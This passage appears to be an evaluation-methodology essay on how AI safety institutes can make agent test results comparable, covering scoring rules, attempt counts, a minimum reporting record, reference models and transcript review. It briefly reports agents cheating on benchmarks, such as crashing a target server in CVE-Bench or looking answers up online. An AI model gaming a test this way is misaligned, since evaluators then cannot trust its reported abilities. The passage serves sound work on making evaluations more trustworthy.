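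The whole gap comes from correctness, since agent B was almost perfectly safe in both pipelines. It met 91.3% of the individual correctness criteria in Singapore and 85.6% in Korea, a difference of less than 6 points. Requiring the agent to meet every criterion widened the difference to 23 points. A strict scoring rule can therefore greatly exaggerate the difference between two pipelines.

The institutes also set different limits on run length. Singapore stopped runs after 60 steps, while Korea stopped them after 150 messages, and one step can contain several messages. On Korea's tasks, 17 of Singapore's 180 runs reached the limit, and Singapore left them out of its scores. If those runs counted as failures, the two pipelines' success counts would be almost the same, at 12 each for agent A, 20 and 19 for agent B, and 10 and 11 for agent C.

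Readers can make this correction because Baek and colleagues print the counts beside the percentages. The counts also reveal a probable typing error. The table lists agent A as meeting 80.0% of the safety criteria on Singapore's tasks in Singapore's pipeline, but the count beside it, 242 out of 284, is 85.2%.

### One attempt against three

Suppose institutes A and B test the same model on the same 100 tasks. A gives the model one attempt at each task and reports 42%. B gives it three attempts, counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, and reports 66%.

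The two figures aren't enough to tell whether B's setup got more out of the model, because the effect of extra attempts depends on how the model's chance of success varies between tasks. If the model has a chance p of solving a task in one attempt, its chance of solving it in at least one of three is 1 − (1 − p)³. Extra attempts therefore help only on tasks that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

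| The model's chances in A's setup | One attempt | Any of three | What B's 66% would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves 42 tasks, never solves 58 | 42% | 42% | B's setup did much better |
| Always solves 10, solves 64 half the time, never solves 26 | 42% | 66% | No difference |
| Has a 42% chance on every task | 42% | 80% | B's setup did worse |

The first and last rows are the extremes. The curve 1 − (1 − p)³ bends downwards, so an uneven spread of chances always lowers the three-attempt average. Every pattern with a one-attempt average of 42% therefore gives a three-attempt average between 42% and about 80%.

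In the 2025 agent test, Seah and colleagues ran 79 hacking tasks ten times each. One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 45 of the tasks, and the other model did so for 39. The score therefore depended on the number of attempts for about half of the tasks. They suggest that future exercises consider reporting whether a model succeeds in any of several attempts.

B could settle the question by publishing the number of successes on each task. Both of these invented records give 66% under its rule:

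| Successes in three attempts | Tasks, first record | Tasks, second record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 34 |
| One | 24 | 6 |
| Two | 24 | 12 |
| Three | 18 | 48 |
| Share of all 300 attempts that succeeded | 42% | 58% |

The first record matches A's result exactly. In the second, B's setup succeeded in 58% of single attempts and A's in 42%, so B's probably got more out of the model.

A could also narrow the range by giving the model a second attempt at each task. If the average stayed at 42% and the model solved 58% of the tasks at least once in two attempts, its three-attempt score would have to be between 64% and 70%, ignoring sampling error. That would reduce the range from 38 points to about 6.

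### A minimum record

Two institutes can make their results comparable without publishing a full technical report. The record below lists the most important fields and how the institutes must treat each one.

| Field | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Task set, with its version and a code for each task | Must match | A changed or missing task changes the average |
| Grading program, or judge model, prompt and rubric | Must match | Judges and people often disagree about the same transcript |
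| Rules for the agent, such as internet access | Must match | An agent that can look up the answer is taking a different test |
| State of the safeguards | Must match | Refusals can look like lack of ability |
| Model version | Must match if the institutes want to check each other's result | Two checkpoints may differ in ability |
| Prompt, scaffold and tuning effort | May differ if stated | Prompting was the main known difference in the SQuAD2.0 test, where scores differed by 9 points |
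| Temperature, top-p, top-k and reasoning effort | May differ if stated | The best values depend on the model |
| Company or hardware that ran the model | May differ if stated | Some institutes can't use the same service |
| Attempts per task and scoring rule | Needs results for each attempt | 42% and 66% can describe the same performance |
| Interrupted and invalid runs | Needs results for each attempt | Leaving out 17 runs changed Singapore's scores |
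| Token limit | Needs the tokens used in each attempt | Readers can recalculate both scores at the lower limit |

The record follows the Network's guidance, which allows prompts to differ but requires the same grading. If the prompts differ, the comparison is between two combinations of model and setup and should be reported that way.

If two institutes graded differently but kept their outputs, either one can regrade both sets. Regrading can't fix a mismatch in the rules for agents. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, propose that each benchmark have standard expectations for what agents may and may not do. The rules for a hacking benchmark could state that crashing the target server doesn't count as a solution, which would rule out the cheating that CAISI found in CVE-Bench.

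The last three fields need a file with one row per attempt. These rows are invented:

| Task | Attempt | Result | Tokens used | How it ended | Change after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T017 | 1 | Failure | 2,500,000 | Token limit | None |
| T017 | 2 | Success | 840,000 | Correct answer | None |
| T018 | 1 | Failure | 310,000 | Correct answer | Was a success; the agent found the answer online |
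| T018 | 2 | Interrupted | 95,000 | Server fault | None |

For 100 tasks with three attempts each, the file has 300 rows. Readers can use it to work out the score under any of the common rules, count interrupted runs either way, drop a task that turns out to be faulty and calculate the uncertainty. If both institutes use the same task codes, readers can also make a paired comparison.

The file contains no questions or answers, so an institute can publish it even if the test is secret. The optional part of Every Eval Ever that stores individual results could hold the file, with a few more fields.

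### Reference models

When two institutes' scores differ, even a complete record can't show how much of the gap comes from their pipelines and how much from the models. The institutes can measure the difference between pipelines by both running the same *reference model*. An open-weight model works well because each institute can keep a copy and check its hash, while a company can change or withdraw a model it hosts. The pilot used Llama 3.1 405B, and the gap on GSM8K led Singapore to the problem in its software.

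Suppose institutes A and B both run the same reference model with one attempt per task, and A gets 40% while B gets 52%. B's pipeline is then probably more favourable, at least to this model. If A has reported 45% for one new model and B reports 55% for another, the 10-point gap is no evidence that either institute tested a better model.

Subtracting 12 points from all of B's scores would go too far, however, because pipelines don't affect every model equally. On Singapore's tasks in the 2026 test, the Singapore and Korean scores differed by less than 4 points for agents A and C. If the institutes had used those two as references, they would have concluded that their pipelines were equivalent and attributed the 23-point gap for agent B to something else. Several reference models are better than one, and at least one should resemble the models under test.

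The reference model also needs a mid-range score. One model in the agent test succeeded in about 56% of attempts on the easier hacking benchmark but only about 8% on Cybench. A pipeline fault that halved its Cybench score would lower it by only 4 points, a drop that is hard to tell from chance. As models improve, institutes will have to replace old reference models. Running both the old and new ones for one round would let readers link the two sets of results.

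### Transcripts and version numbers

The pilot institutes couldn't explain their GSM8K gap from the scores and settings they had recorded. They found the cause by reading each other's logs. Institutes comparing results could therefore exchange at least the transcripts of tasks where their results disagree. In the example with A and B, these would be the tasks that one institute's model nearly always solved and the other's nearly always failed.

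Transcripts also reveal faulty tasks. In the agent test, the instructions for one task referred to a file called "encrypt.txt", but the actual file was "encrypt.py". According to Seah and colleagues, this mistake caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files and timeouts, in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. Those tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the faults may have lowered the scores.

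When evaluators correct a task, scores from before and after the correction come from different versions of the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends version numbers in three parts, such as 1.0.0. The first part changes when evaluators substantially redesign the test, the second when they add or adjust something, and the third when they fix a bug. This scheme is weak for comparisons because bug fixes can also raise scores. An institute should list the codes of the tasks that changed in each version, so others can exclude them and compare the rest.

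### Objections

Small institutes may not be able to pay for repeated attempts, reference models and transcript reviews. The Network leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. Filling in the record costs little because most of it comes from the logs, but the reference runs cost more. AISI spent roughly $10 per run on long hacking tasks. At that rate, 100 tasks with three attempts each would cost about $3,000 per model.

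Institutes can save money by testing reference models on questions instead of long agent tasks, but they can't make the sample very small. Singapore's problem on GSM8K lowered its score by 6 points. If two institutes ran the same 100 questions, a gap that size would mean about six questions that only the other institute's run got right, which is just enough evidence to suspect a fault (p ≈ 0.03). With 30 questions, the institutes would probably have missed it. Members could also share the work, as they did in the joint tests, where some ran the models and others translated tasks or analysed transcripts.

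Developers can game a shared task set by training on it, whether or not the institutes use a common record. Institutes can reduce this by keeping tasks private and replacing some in each version. An institute could also adjust its pipeline until its score for a reference model matched its partner's, which would hide a real difference. To prevent this, both institutes could record their reference scores before seeing each other's.

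A format that fixed the values of settings could quickly become outdated. In the agent test, doubling the token limit from 2.5 to 5 million added almost no successes, and the participants could reasonably have chosen 2.5 million as a common standard. Eight months later, AISI found that newer models were still solving more hacking tasks at 50 million. Seah and colleagues had warned that their result might not hold for more capable models. The minimum record avoids this problem because institutes report their token limit but choose its value themselves. The record will still need new fields from time to time, so it needs its own version number.

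Institutes with different mandates will run different tests, and often they should. CAISI compares American and foreign models, while Singapore and South Korea have studied everyday office agents. When the US and UK institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, they had limited time before its release and ran tests that NIST describes as "separate but complementary". This let them cover more ground, but neither checked the other's results. A small set of common tasks would have provided that check but reduced coverage somewhat. The record only has to match where tests overlap, so institutes don't have to agree on what matters.

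A more serious worry is that if every institute ran the same software on the same tasks, they would all have the same faults, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Singapore and South Korea built separate pipelines to see whether the findings held up. Institutes can use a common record format and still keep their pipelines separate.

### Who could adopt the record

UK AISI could start alone by adding the record to Inspect as an export option. South Korea built its 2026 pipeline on Inspect, and CAISI uses Inspect's agent in its own reports, so both could produce the record without negotiating a standard. Singapore runs tests on its own software and would need a converter. Staff would still have to enter the tuning effort and the state of the safeguards by hand.

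Two institutes could also adopt the record by agreement, as Singapore and South Korea agreed on their tasks and criteria. The US and UK institutes are obvious candidates because they have exchanged results before and publish the most reports on individual models. They would have to agree on practical details such as how to count tokens, which they currently do differently.

The Network could spread the record more widely. AISI reported that the Network's members disagreed about how flexible templates should be, but they might accept a record this short. They could try it in a joint test and then attach it to the guidance on agents that they plan to write next. They would also have to name the models they test, at least the open-weight ones, because people outside the exercise can't use an anonymous model as a reference. The Network can't compel its members, so each institute would still have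 to decide to use the record in its own reports.

The EU's AI Office could extend the file of results for each attempt to companies. The Office has run joint tests, and developers that sign the Code of Practice send it their model reports. If it asked them to include the file in those reports, it could check a developer's score against an institute's, even if the public saw only a summary. The Code requires developers to document their results but doesn't require this file, so the Office would probably begin by recommending it.

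A formal standard would take longest. The Network or an institute could write the record as a profile of NIST's documentation template and propose it to ISO's AI committee through the national standards bodies. That route suits fields that are unlikely to change much, such as the number of attempts and the scoring rule. It is less suited to describing scaffolds, because NIST's template leaves them out.
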